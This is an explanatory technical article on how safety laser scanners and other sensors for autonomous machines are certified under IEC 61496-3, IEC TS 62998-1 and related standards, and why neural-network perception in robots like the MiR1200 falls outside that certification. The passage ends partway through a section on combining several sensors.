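# Safety certification of lidars and safety scanners that feed learned perception in autonomous machines

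## What do safety sensors and learned perception each do in an autonomous machine?

Warehouse robots, driverless trucks and automated cars move among people with nobody at the controls. They find people and obstacles with lidars, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and comparing it with the reflected light. A safety laser scanner is a lidar designed to detect people and switch a machine to a safe state. It usually scans one flat plane. Learned perception is software, usually a neural network, trained on data to find and classify objects in sensor readings.

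Independent bodies assess safety laser scanners against standards for functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The resulting certificate does not cover a neural network that reads the scanner's data.

The MiR1200 Pallet Jack is a driverless pallet truck from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots. Its specifications (MiR, 2025) list three safety laser scanners that together detect people all round the robot, five 3D cameras that detect pallets and obstacles, one 3D lidar that detects obstacles, and an ultrasonic sensor that checks the pallet on the forks. According to MiR's *General safety precautions*, only the scanners are safety-rated. Suppose the robot is driving down an aisle at 1.5 metres per second, and a worker steps out from between two racks.

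### From a pulse of light to a stop

SICK's *microScan3 Pro I/O, microScan3 Pro I/O − EFI‑pro* (2023), the manual for a scanner that the German sensor maker sells for vehicles like this one, describes the chain of events in detail. The scanner emits infrared pulses about four nanoseconds long, and a rotating mirror sweeps them across a fan of up to 275 degrees. When a pulse strikes the worker's leg, some of the light returns. The delay Δt between sending and receiving gives the distance:

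*d = c × Δt / 2*

Here *c* is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Engineers call this time-of-flight ranging. Light travels to an object three metres away and back in 20 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. SICK gives a typical uncertainty of ±25 millimetres for the shorter-range versions, equivalent to a timing error of about a sixth of a nanosecond.

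At the faster setting, the mirror turns once every 30 milliseconds and the scanner takes a reading every 0.51 degrees. Four metres away, neighbouring readings are about 36 millimetres apart, so roughly two fall on a leg 70 millimetres wide, the size SICK uses for detecting people from a vehicle.

The scanner then compares each distance with the protective field, a zone that an engineer has drawn in the configuration software. A reading shorter than the distance to the field's outline means that something is inside. By default, the scanner reacts only after detecting the intrusion in two successive scans. It then switches off a pair of electrical outputs, which carry about 24 volts while the field is clear, and the vehicle's safety controller applies the brakes. A severed cable also removes the voltage, so it stops the vehicle too. At the fastest settings, two 30-millisecond scans and 10 milliseconds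 of processing give a response time of 70 milliseconds, during which our robot travels 105 millimetres.

No step in this chain depends on what the object is, so a carton in the protective field stops the robot just as a leg does. Stopping for cartons reduces productivity somewhat, but it means the scanner does not have to recognise people, which is a hard problem.

The field has to be long enough for the robot to stop in time. SICK's calculation starts from the stopping distance and adds several supplements. For a hypothetical robot at 1.5 metres per second, the sum might look like this:

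| Contribution | Length |
|---|---|
| Braking distance (assumed) | 1,000 mm |
| Travel while the vehicle's controller reacts (assumed 100 ms) | 150 mm |
| Travel while the scanner reacts (70 ms) | 105 mm |
| Supplement for the scanner's measurement tolerance | 65 mm |
| Supplement for feet, which extend ahead of the detected leg | 150 mm |
| **Protective field length** | **1,470 mm** |

A retroreflector within six metres of the field, such as a reflective marker on a rack, adds another 350 millimetres because it can distort the measurement. The calculation counts only the vehicle's speed, since SICK assumes that the person notices the danger and stands still.

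### From a point cloud to a new path

The robot's 3D lidar also measures distance with laser light, but in many directions above and below the horizontal. Each reading consists of a distance *d*, a horizontal angle *θ* and a vertical angle *φ*, and trigonometry turns these into a point in space:

*x = d cos φ cos θ*, *y = d cos φ sin θ*, *z = d sin φ*

Together, these points form a point cloud. A lidar with 128 lasers that takes 1,024 readings per laser in each turn, at ten turns a second, can produce 1.3 million points a second. The points carry no labels, so the neural network has to infer whether a cluster of them is a worker, a pillar or a roll of shrink-wrap. It typically outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a class and a confidence score.

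Automated Warehouse's *Mobile Industrial Robots launches MiR1200 autonomous pallet jack* describes how the MiR1200 uses an NVIDIA Jetson, a compact computer suited to running neural networks, to combine data from depth cameras and 3D lidar and find obstacles on the floor and overhead. The system also learns to recognise a whole pallet and does not rely on finding the pockets for the forks, Todd Wilson of MiR explained in Machine Design's *AI-Powered Pallet Jack Detects Warehouse Obstacles* (2025). The robot can therefore pick up a pallet that is partly hidden or wrapped in film.

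The detections go to a planner. According to the guide for the MiR250, another MiR robot (copy hosted on manuals.online), two programs share this work. A global planner computes a route across the map, and a local planner continuously steers around obstacles that are not on the map. When the software detects the worker from several metres away, the local planner can slow the robot or change its path, so the protective field usually stays empty. If the network misses the worker, the robot keeps moving until the worker's leg enters the protective field and the scanner commands a stop.

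The safety scanner can protect a person only where its scan plane meets some part of their body. SICK recommends a plane about 150 millimetres above the floor, and no more than 200, so that the scanner also detects someone lying down. MiR warns that only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors may detect something at any other height, and that the robot cannot reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets. Learned perception thus covers a far larger volume than the scanners do, but it has no safety rating, so nobody has graded how often it will fail to prevent a collision. A MiR product sheet advertises "AI-based obstacle detection" as a feature that enhances safety, and it may well prevent some collisions.

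Learned perception can also distinguish people from other objects, which a protective field cannot. In the PROTECT project, two German research institutes are building a prototype that does this with cameras (Fraunhofer IKS, *PROTECT*). A machine with that ability could keep working when a carton crosses its path and stop only for a person, but it would not stop for a person whom the network mistook for a carton.

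Both routes can start in the same scanner. SICK's *nanoScan3* product page describes the company's smallest safety scanner as "2-In-1", for safety and for localization, meaning that the vehicle can also use the distance readings to work out where it is. Those readings leave the scanner over Ethernet, separately from the stop outputs. *microScan3, outdoorScan3, nanoScan3* (2021), SICK's guide to this data output, tells integrators not to use it for safety-related applications. A neural network that reads this output is therefore using measurements outside the scanner's safety rating, however good the network is. One weakness is that the continuous data stream uses UDP, a network protocol that does not guarantee that packets arrive, arrive in order, or arrive only once. A receiver can detect a missing packet but cannot request it again.

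### How engineers grade a safety function

Stopping when a person is near is a safety function, meaning one whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. Engineers grade how dependably a control system performs a safety function, based partly on its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the machine unable to carry out the safety function, so a fault that only makes the machine stop unnecessarily doesn't count.

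Machine builders use two grading schemes. ISO 13849 defines Performance Levels (PL) from a, the lowest, to e. IEC 61508 and its machinery counterpart, IEC 62061, define Safety Integrity Levels (SIL), of which machines use 1 to 3. The German industry association ZVEI notes in its comparison of the two schemes that either can be used to evaluate a machine. The PL bands below follow Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* and are listed with the corresponding SILs.

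| PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

SICK specifies a PFH of 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the microScan3. That is about one dangerous failure every 1,400 years for a scanner running day and night, or about 0.7 a year across a fleet of a thousand. The PFHs of the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes add up, so the complete safety function always has a higher PFH than the scanner alone.

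The scanner's PFH falls in the band for PL e, but SICK rates the device PL d and SIL 2. A low PFH is not enough for the higher level, because a Performance Level also depends on the architecture of the circuit, how many dangerous faults its self-tests catch, and precautions against a single event disabling several parts at once, as Keyence's *PL Parameters* explains. Protective sensors also have a separate grade, the Type of IEC 61496, which covers the optics and detection principle as well as the electronics; the microScan3 is Type 3. Trade literature sometimes confuses these grades. For example, Shepard's *How Safety Laser Scanners Can Protect People and Machines* pairs PL d with SIL 3, one level above the SIL 2 that SICK states for its scanner.

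Cars have a separate standard, ISO 26262, which assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D based on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. Because the method differs, an ASIL does not translate directly into a PL or a SIL.

### Three ways to miss a person

PFH covers random hardware faults, in which a component wears out or breaks unpredictably. For example, one of the scanner's output transistors might fail in the "on" position, so that it could no longer signal a stop. SICK's design guards against this by using two outputs and switching each off several times a second, for at most 300 microseconds, to check that the voltage drops. If a test fails, the scanner turns off at least one of the two outputs and the machine stops.

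Systematic faults come from mistakes in design, configuration or use, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) studied how companies set up scanners on transport vehicles and narrow-aisle trucks. Its *Using laser scanners* (2015) reports that users often ignored the supplements that manufacturers prescribe. In the example above, leaving out the supplements for measurement tolerance and a nearby reflector would make the field 415 millimetres too short, and the robot could hit the worker even if every component worked correctly. Similarly, if a MiR1200 carries a pallet whose dimensions do not match the scanner's configuration file, the protective fields are inadequate and the robot or its load may collide with people, according to MiR's *Pallet and payload specifications*.

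A functional insufficiency is a hazard that arises when a system works as designed but its design cannot handle the situation. SICK states that its scanner does not detect transparent objects, and MiR lists transparent, glossy, reflective and light-emitting materials as ones its robots cannot detect reliably. A scanner whose pulses pass through a sheet of clear plastic has no fault for a self-test to find. Likewise, a neural network can run on fault-free hardware and still fail to recognise a crouching worker. Functional insufficiency is the central difficulty for learned perception, and a PFH figure does not measure it.

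### Two meanings of "certified sensor model"

In industry, "certified sensor model" usually means a type of scanner, with a part number, that an independent body has assessed for functional safety. In robot simulation, the phrase can refer to software that imitates a sensor's output in a virtual scene. Developers use this software to test a robot or generate training data for its neural network before the hardware exists.

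NVIDIA mixed the two vocabularies in June 2025. In *European Robot Makers Adopt NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse and Halos*, Huang wrote that SICK was "integrating new certified sensor models", as well as lidars, safety scanners and cameras, into Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. The same announcement reported that NVIDIA's inspection laboratory was accredited for functional safety inspections in robotics, so a reader could easily assume that "certified" also referred to functional safety. Demaitre (2025) repeated the phrase in the trade press without explaining it, in *NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse, and Halos to aid European robotics developers*.

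In the simulator's documentation, NVIDIA's *Non-Visual Sensors*, "certified" has a much narrower meaning. It means that the lidar's manufacturer has verified the configuration and that the configuration was tested before release. Such software is more accurately called a manufacturer-verified simulation model. Three months after the announcement, SICK (2025) instead called its new simulation models "validated". These include models of the nanoScan3 and the microScan3, so "microScan3" can now mean either a physical device rated Performance Level d (PL d) or a file that simulates the device's optics but has no Performance Level and cannot stop a robot.

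Anyone who hears that a machine has certified sensors still needs to find out what the certificate covers, what the machine can safely do within the sensors' physical limits, and what simulation adds to the evidence.

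## What does a safety certificate for a laser scanner attest?

A safety certificate for a laser scanner attests that an independent body has examined that type of device and found that it meets particular standards for a stated use. The central standard, IEC 61496 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electro-sensitive protective equipment (ESPE), which detects people without touching them and makes a machine stop. Part 1 contains the general requirements, and Part 3, whose current edition is *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds requirements for laser scanners and similar devices.

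The manufacturer does most of the certification work. Before it approaches an assessor, it has to decide what the scanner is for, choose the standards that fit, design the device so that faults stop the machine, and test it.

### Stating the use and choosing the standards

Suppose a company is developing a scanner for driverless pallet trucks. It starts by specifying the smallest object the scanner will detect, the maximum distance, the scanning angle and the response time. The IEC allows a minimum object size from 30 to 200 millimetres, and the size may vary with distance. To detect legs, the company might choose 70 millimetres.

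Part 3 applies to 2D and 3D devices that send out near-infrared light and detect its diffuse reflection, the light that a rough surface such as cloth scatters in all directions. The detection zone of a 2D device is no thicker than the smallest object it detects, so a zone for 70-millimetre objects can be up to 70 millimetres thick. A scanner that sweeps several separate planes still counts as 2D. A 3D device monitors a thicker zone, which might be a pyramid or a cone. Examples include a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance at many pixels at once, and a laser scanner with two moving mirrors at right angles. The standard has covered 3D devices only since its 2018 edition, according to the list of changes in *Safety of machinery* (2019), the version published by SIST, the Slovenian standards institute.

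Part 3 does not address "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected". A company can use it to show that a scanner detects a 70-millimetre object in the zone, but not that the scanner can tell a person from a carton. If the company added a neural network to do that, it would have to find requirements for the network elsewhere. Part 3 also has no requirements or tests for outdoor use, so a scanner can comply without being tested in rain, fog or snow. Where the series lacks the necessary provisions, Part 1 refers manufacturers to a separate specification, IEC TS 62998-1 (SIST, 2020).

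The light's peak wavelength must also be between 820 and 1,100 nanometres. Earlier editions set the upper limit at 946 and then 950 nanometres. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2008), the European version of the second edition, explains that the range was based on the components then available and on research into clothing materials. A fabric that reflects enough light at 900 nanometres may reflect much less at another wavelength, so the research does not automatically apply to other wavelengths. IEC offers the standard only as a guide for devices outside the range and for those that rely on light from another source.

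The company also needs other standards. For the software and complex chips in a modern scanner, Part 1 refers to IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, the functional safety standards that define SIL and PL. IEC 60825-1 covers the risk of eye injury from the laser.

### Why a Type is more than a SIL or a PL

The company also has to choose a Type. Part 3 recognises only Types 2 and 3, which differ in how the device behaves when something breaks, how well it withstands its surroundings and how reliably it detects an object. Part 1 ties each Type to a SIL and a PL, and DGUV's *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015) condenses the rules:

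| Type | SIL | PL | Open to laser scanners under Part 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | c | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | d | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | e | No |

Since Part 3 has no Type 4, a laser scanner that complies with it is suitable for safety functions up to PL d. This is another reason the microScan3 is rated PL d even though its PFH falls in the band for PL e. A machine builder who needs PL e has to use another kind of device, such as a Type 4 light curtain, which detects a person interrupting a row of light beams. Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, sells Type 4 light curtains for this purpose.

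To explain why the standard does not simply use SIL or PL, Thomas Bömer of DGUV's research institute gives the example of a device that a manufacturer might label "Type 2, SIL 3". SIL 3 is the highest level used for machines, while Type 2 stands for a fairly modest reduction in risk, so a buyer could not tell how much to rely on the device. Some manufacturers had applied the SIL only to the reliability of the hardware, ignoring design and programming mistakes and the effects of the surroundings. Bömer called for the inconsistency to be corrected urgently.

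A scanner with excellent electronics but optics that cope badly with bright light shows how both labels could seem justified. Its circuits might fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours, yet it would still miss a worker whenever the sun shines through the loading door. Part 1 therefore limits the risk reduction according to the electronics, optical performance, detection principle and resistance to environmental and electromagnetic influences, all of which the Type covers.

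The table does not restrict the PFH a manufacturer may publish. DGUV notes that a Type 2 device can have a PFH below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit for SIL 1 and PL c. A buyer who sees a low PFH on a data sheet therefore still has to check the Type.

### Designing the scanner to detect its own faults

Next, the company designs the electronics and optics and works out what each possible fault would do. Some faults disable the scanner completely, as when the laser stops firing. Others only weaken it and are harder to notice. A scanner with an ageing laser, for example, might still detect a white shirt but miss a black trouser leg. IEC gives three examples of such deterioration: the scanner can no longer detect objects as small as before, it can no longer detect objects as dark as before, or it measures position less accurately.

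One solution is to put a reference object inside the scanner, outside the detection zone, and measure it on every turn of the mirror. The object's distance and the amount of light it should return are known, so a change in either reading reveals a fault. The microScan3 scans up to 275 degrees, which leaves at least 85 degrees of each turn where such a check could take place.

When the scanner finds a dangerous fault, it must enter a lock-out condition, in which its outputs stay off and the machine cannot run. The 2008 edition, which covered only Type 3, required the scanner to lock out within its normal response time after a complete loss of detection, and within five seconds after a deterioration in detection. If the fault remained, the lock-out had to persist even after the power was switched off and on. The 2025 edition leaves most of the general fault rules to Part 1.

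A Type 2 device can take longer to lock out. It tests itself periodically, and if it has deteriorated, it must lock out no later than the next test. If it tests itself more than once a minute, the limit is now one minute, up from five seconds in the 2018 edition, as IEC's commented version shows. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in five seconds and 90 metres in a minute, so the difference between the Types can matter a great deal on a vehicle.

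The analysis also has to consider combinations of problems, because a slightly weak laser may be harmless behind a clean window but dangerous behind a dusty one. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2005), a version of the 2001 edition, treats the weak laser and the dust together as a single fault, so the scanner has to respond to them as it would to any other fault. A harmless fault may also go unnoticed and be followed by another. The 2008 edition required that the scanner not fail dangerously however many further faults occurred, while the 2018 edition required this for only one further fault.

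Engineers check the analysis by fault injection, creating faults on purpose and observing the result. Part 3 includes a catalogue of single faults to inject, with a table for arrays of distance-measuring elements such as those in time-of-flight cameras. For example, they might disconnect a component or short-circuit an output and confirm that the scanner locks out in time.

The company then estimates how often the remaining hardware faults will be dangerous, which gives the PFH. For the microScan3 the figure is 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and its reciprocal is the mean time between dangerous failures:

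*1 / (8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour) = 12,500,000 hours*

No scanner will last the 1,400 years that this represents, of course. The figure describes a failure rate during the device's useful life, before its parts wear out. If a scanner runs day and night for 20 years, or 175,200 hours, the probability of at least one dangerous failure is about 1.4%:

*1 − e^(−175,200 × 8 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.014*

The calculation covers only random hardware faults in the scanner. It assumes that a scanner without a fault will detect the person. That depends on the optics, which the company has to test separately.

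### Black, white and reflective test pieces

Part 3 defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces anywhere in the detection zone. For a 2D scanner, the test pieces are cylinders whose diameter equals the size of the smallest object the scanner is rated to detect. CENELEC describes three of these cylinders, each with an effective length of at least 300 millimetres.

The black cylinder has a diffuse reflectance of 1.6 to 2.0% at the scanner's wavelength, and engineers use 1.8% in calculations. The German accident insurers' research institute derived this value from measurements of black velvet, corduroy, plastic foam, a rubber boot, a synthetic material and shoe leather, so the cylinder represents a person in very dark clothes. The white cylinder reflects 80 to 90% of the light, roughly 47 times as much. The signal from a large matt surface falls with the square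 of the distance, so a white surface can return as strong a signal as a black one from almost seven times as far away. A lidar's advertised range is therefore hard to interpret unless the maker also states how reflective the target was.

The third cylinder has a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source, like the strips on a high-visibility vest. The scanner has to measure this cylinder correctly as well as the others, but a very strong signal can overload the receiver and distort the measured distance. The 2008 edition requires material with a retroreflection coefficient of at least 330 candelas per lux per square metre. A perfectly white matt surface has a coefficient of about 0.32. The reflective cylinder therefore returns about a thousand times as much light as perfect white, and nearly 60,000 times as much as the black cylinder, assuming that the material behaves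 in infrared as it does in visible light.

These test pieces also limit what the certificate covers. IEC warns that a scanner may not detect objects darker than the clothing on which the minimum reflectivity is based. A compliant scanner also cannot detect a mirror-like object, such as a polished steel post, if the object reflects nearly all of the light in another direction and its diffuse reflection is weaker than that of the black test piece.

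The laser spots also have to be close enough together to detect the test piece, a cylinder. In an example IEC gives, neighbouring beams are no more than half the cylinder's diameter apart. If each spot is also no wider than half the diameter, at least one complete spot will land on the cylinder wherever it stands. For a 70-millimetre cylinder, the beams can be up to 35 millimetres apart. With one reading every 0.51 degrees, as in the microScan3's faster setting, the beams are that far apart about 3.9 metres from the scanner. Detecting the same cylinder from farther away would require a finer angular step or a different method of proof.

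The 2008 edition also requires the scanner to detect moving cylinders, at any speed up to 1.6 metres per second (a brisk walk), within the stated response time. The company has to calculate this time for the worst case, in which a leg enters the field just after the beam has passed. The microScan3's 70 milliseconds cover this case because they include two full turns of the mirror, so the scanner will usually respond a little faster.

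### How often may a working scanner miss?

No measurement is exact, so even a scanner without a fault can miss a test piece. CENELEC sets the minimum probability of detection at 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ throughout the detection zone, or about one miss in 3.4 million. The 2001 edition has the same value, and both editions cover only Type 3 devices. The value for Type 3 is almost certainly unchanged in the current edition. The changes that IEC lists for 2025 include a new minimum for Type 2 but none for Type 3, and SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a late draft of the current edition, also mentions a change only for Type 2.

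When a test piece stands exactly on the border of the detection zone, about half of the measured distances will be too long and fall outside the zone. A scanner that counted only readings inside the zone would miss the test piece about half the time. To prevent this, manufacturers add a tolerance zone beyond the border and count readings there as detections too. If the measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a tolerance zone 5σ wide leaves a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ that a reading will fall beyond it.

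The field calculation for our pallet robot included 65 millimetres for measurement tolerance. If random error accounted for all of it and one reading were enough, the standard deviation σ would be 13 millimetres. In practice, part of the margin has to cover systematic errors, such as those from temperature or the object's colour.

Scanners often require several measurements to agree before they stop the machine, since otherwise a speck of dust could cause a stop. If one measurement in a thousand is false, and the errors are independent, two false measurements in a row occur only once in a million. But the same rule makes it harder to detect a real person. If the probability of detection in one measurement is *p*, the probability that *M* out of *M* measurements detect the person is:

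*P = p^M*

To keep *P* at the required value, each measurement has to be more reliable:

*p = (1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷)^(1/M) ≈ 1 − (2.9 × 10⁻⁷) / M*

The table below shows the effect for a scanner that takes one measurement per 30-millisecond turn and needs 10 milliseconds for processing.

| Measurements that must agree (*M*) | *P* if each detects with *p* = 0.99 | Miss probability allowed per measurement | Margin for random error | Response time |
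|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0σ | 40 ms |
| 2 | 98% | 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1σ | 70 ms |
| 5 | 95% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3σ | 160 ms |
| 10 | 90% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.4σ | 310 ms |

A sensor that detects a person 99% of the time in each measurement would miss one person in ten if ten measurements had to agree. For a scanner that is already very accurate, widening the margin from 5.0σ to 5.4σ makes up for this loss. That adds about 5 millimetres when σ is 13 millimetres. The longer response time adds far more distance. At 1.5 metres per second, our robot travels 60 millimetres in 40 milliseconds but 465 millimetres in 310.

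The formula assumes that errors in successive measurements are independent, which is reasonable for electronic noise but not for errors whose cause persists from one turn to the next. If a coat is too dark for the scanner, all ten measurements will miss it, and so will the next ten.

The probability of a miss and the PFH measure different things. CENELEC states explicitly that the probability of detection has nothing to do with the probability of faults. Suppose that people step to the very edge of the robot's field ten times an hour. At 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per entry, the scanner would miss someone at the first opportunity 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is 36 times the rate of dangerous failures given by its PFH. However, a miss caused by noise lasts only until the scanner has two good readings in a row. This typically takes no more than another 60 milliseconds, in which the robot travels 90 millimetres.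 A dangerous hardware failure could leave the robot without protection for hours.

### Bright light, dirt and stray echoes

A scanner that works in a clean, dim laboratory may not work in a warehouse, so the company has to repeat its tests under less favourable conditions. According to Pilz, certification under Part 1 requires tests covering temperature and humidity, electrical interference, mechanical stress, housing protection and external light. For stationary devices, the mechanical tests include two shock classes, with accelerations of up to 15 g and 25 g.

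Part 3 adds tests for the way a scanner measures distance. Other light can mask the faint reflection from a dark trouser leg, so engineers shine lamps at the scanner both directly and off a reflecting background. The 2008 edition also includes stroboscopic light. Interference from another scanner of the same design can be harder to handle, because its pulses look exactly like the ones the receiver is meant to detect. For 3D devices, IEC illustrates this test with two identical units, first facing each other and then side by side.

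The 2025 edition includes a test for multipath reflection, which occurs when light takes a detour on its way back to the scanner. Suppose a leg is 2 metres from the scanner. Light that returns directly travels 4 metres, but some of the light may bounce from the leg to a shiny cabinet before returning, travelling 5 metres in all. The scanner halves the total path to get the distance, so this light places the leg 2.5 metres away. If the field ends at 2.2 metres and the detoured light dominates the signal, the scanner will report the field as empty.

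Dirt on the window weakens the light on its way out and again on its way back. If a layer of dust lets 80% of the light through, only 64% of the original signal remains. To make the test repeatable, engineers cover the window with a foil that simulates an even layer of dirt, and the 2008 edition shows correct and incorrect ways to position it. That edition also lists condensation, vibration and variations in the supply voltage among the influences that must not reduce detection below the stated limits. A scanner that detects too much dirt can switch off its outputs, which is safe but stops the machine.

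Part 3 also allows a "zone with limited detection capability" between the scanner's window and the start of the detection zone. If this limited zone extends more than 50 millimetres, the manufacturer has to take extra measures so that nobody can be there undetected. An object in the limited zone must not weaken detection farther out. If it does, the scanner has to detect the problem and lock out.

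### Who issues the certificate

The company takes its design documents, fault analysis and test results to an independent certification body. The foreword to Part 3 states that "IEC itself does not provide any attestation of conformity" and that IEC is not responsible for the services of the certification bodies that do. An "IEC certificate" is therefore another organisation's judgement that a product meets an IEC standard. In North America, candidates include Intertek, NSF International and UL Solutions, which appear in sponsored entries on a shop page for IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2001). These advertisements don't establish that the companies have ever assessed a laser scanner, so a buyer should check the certification body's accreditation.

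The assessor examines a type of device, usually by studying the documents and testing samples, and does not test every unit that leaves the factory. Some of the evidence comes from the supplier. Under the 2008 edition, for example, the supplier provides the test pieces, although someone has to verify the black one's reflectance by measurement. The assessor may also check some requirements, such as the exact position of the detection zone's border, by inspecting the supplier's calculations. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how well the assessor understands the technology.

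The warnings about this in Part 3 have become stronger over time. The 2001 edition contains none. The 2008 and 2018 editions recommend an independent expert review because so much depends on specialised analysis and measurement techniques. The 2025 edition adds that if such a review cannot establish a high level of confidence, "these devices would not be suitable for use in safety related applications". This warning concerns devices that only have to detect whether something is present, which is much simpler than recognising what it is.

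In Europe, independent assessment also has legal significance. A standard is harmonised when the European Union lists it in its Official Journal, and authorities then presume that a product complying with the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Pilz writes that IEC 61496 is not harmonised and that manufacturers of ESPE therefore need a type examination from an independent body. DGUV reported in 2015 that Part 1 was harmonised but Part 3 was not. The two accounts of Part 1 probably differ because they concern different editions. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) adopts the current Part 3 as a European standard without changes, but adoption alone does not make it harmonised.

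If the scanner passes the assessment, the assessing body issues a certificate that typically identifies the manufacturer, the model, the standards and their editions, and the ratings. The edition matters because a scanner certified under the 2008 edition met somewhat different requirements from one certified under the 2025 edition.

### What the machine builder still has to do

The certificate applies only if the machine builder follows the conditions in the scanner's manual, including the mounting position, permitted temperatures, tolerance zone and response time for each setting. Part 3 does not prescribe the size or position of the detection zone on a particular machine, or define which machine states are dangerous. IEC leaves the application to an agreement between the equipment supplier, the machine's user and the authority that enforces safety rules. The machine's supplier or user also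 has to decide whether Type 2 or Type 3 is suitable.

Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* explains that the scanner is only one component of the safety function. A machine with a certified scanner can therefore still be dangerous, for instance if the builder connects the scanner to a controller with a lower rating.

The builder also has to use the scanner's safety-related output. A Type 3 scanner normally signals a stop through at least two switched outputs, but Part 3 lets a single safety-related data interface replace them if the interface and its communication protocol meet additional requirements. A network cable can therefore carry a certified stop signal, but sending distance readings over the same cable does not make them safety-related.

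## How are 3D, outdoor and automotive sensors certified?

A test with infrared light and a black cylinder cannot show whether an ultrasonic sensor detects people, because the sensor uses sound. The scanner standard, IEC 61496-3, also has no tests for rain, and a delivery robot's lidar has to work in it. Manufacturers of such devices can use IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification published in May 2019. IEC issues a technical specification instead of a full standard when a technology is still developing or its members cannot yet agree. Carmakers and their suppliers use ISO 26262 instead.

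### When IEC TS 62998-1 applies

IEC wrote the specification to fill a gap between two groups of standards. Product standards such as IEC 61496 contain precise tests, but only for particular technologies, typical indoor conditions and adult bodies. General standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 apply to almost any electronic control system, but they give sensor designers too little guidance on detection. An engineer could follow ISO 13849, build a radar from reliable parts and still produce a device that fails to detect people in heavy rain.

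A manufacturer can use the specification when a sensor protects people, the functional safety standards treat the sensor as part of the control system, and no product standard has all the necessary provisions. IEC calls a single such device a safety-related sensor, and several working together a safety-related sensor system. The specification focuses on systematic capability, which is the degree of confidence that design mistakes will not make the safety function fail. Systematic capability is rated from SC 1 to SC 4, and SC 2 corresponds to SIL 2.

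Unlike the scanner standard, the specification also covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects, although further requirements apply if a neural network does this. It also covers a wider range of people and the equipment they use. In a hospital or a metro station, for example, a sensor may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. An annex gives body measurements for children, whose legs can be thinner than the 70-millimetre cylinder used for adults.

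The designer then divides the space the sensor covers into a safety-related zone, where the sensor has to detect people dependably enough to protect them, and an automation-related zone, where it supplies data for tasks such as navigation. A lidar that measures distances out to 50 metres might have a safety-related zone of only four metres.

### Performance classes and bad weather

IEC grades these sensors by performance class. The machine builder works out which PL or SIL the safety function needs and looks up the corresponding minimum class. IEC did not link these classes to the Types of IEC 61496, in order to keep the scheme simple and prevent misuse.

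The specification also limits how often rain, fog, dust or other interference may stop the sensor from detecting someone. IEC calculates the limits from the demand rate, which is the number of times an hour that the safety function has to act.

Suppose that weather may cause at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, the upper end of the PL d band. If four people enter the zone each hour, the sensor can miss no more than one in four million of them because of weather. No test team can stage four million entries in fog, so a manufacturer has to rely partly on analysis. It might measure how much fog of a given density weakens the signal, then compare the result with the weakest signal the receiver can reliably detect.

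The manufacturer can also narrow the conditions that the assessment covers. IEC counts a miss as a loss of detection capability only if it happens within the limits of use that the manufacturer has specified. If those limits include only fog with a visibility of 50 metres or more, the assessment does not cover fog with a visibility of 30 metres. The machine builder then needs another way to stop the machine when visibility drops below 50 metres. SICK's outdoorScan3, a safety laser scanner for outdoor vehicles, is one device certified under this specification.

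### Sending confidence along with a measurement

A conventional safety scanner sends one safety-related signal, either to stop or to carry on. Under IEC TS 62998-1, a sensor can output a decision, such as whether a person is in the zone, or a measurement, such as the person's distance. It can also send confidence information with either, indicating how far the machine can rely on the output. This is the probability that a decision is correct or, for a measurement, the coverage probability, which is the chance that the true value lies within a stated interval. IEC sets minimum values for both probabilities.

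Imagine a sensor that reports a worker at a distance *d* of 3.00 metres. If its errors are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the machine can work with a more cautious distance:

*d_safe = d − kσ*

With *k* = 5, the chance that the worker is closer than *d_safe* is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the same as the miss probability that the scanner standard allows. In clear air, *σ* might be 20 millimetres, which makes *d_safe* 2.90 metres. In drizzle, *σ* might rise to 60 millimetres, which reduces *d_safe* to 2.70 metres. A machine that receives *σ* with every reading can start braking a little earlier in drizzle, while one that receives only the distance has to assume the drizzle value of *σ* in all weather.

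The IEC distinguishes a sensor's response to a fault from its response to conditions that reduce its accuracy. If the sensor's laser breaks, the sensor signals a fault and the machine goes into a safe state. If drizzle makes the readings less accurate but nothing is broken, the sensor reports lower confidence and keeps working.

Neural networks also attach a confidence score to each detection. A score of 0.99 can be read as a 99% probability of being right only if someone has shown that about 99 in 100 detections with that score are correct under the stated conditions.

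### Combining several sensors

A robot may need several sensors because no single one covers every height or works in all weather. IEC calls combining their outputs "fusion". An integrator who does this has to establish the detection capability, sensing zones, environmental limits, response time and performance class again for the whole system.

Consider a laser sensor and a radar that watch the same area, each of which misses one person in a thousand. If either can stop the machine, and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss someone is:

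*10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶*

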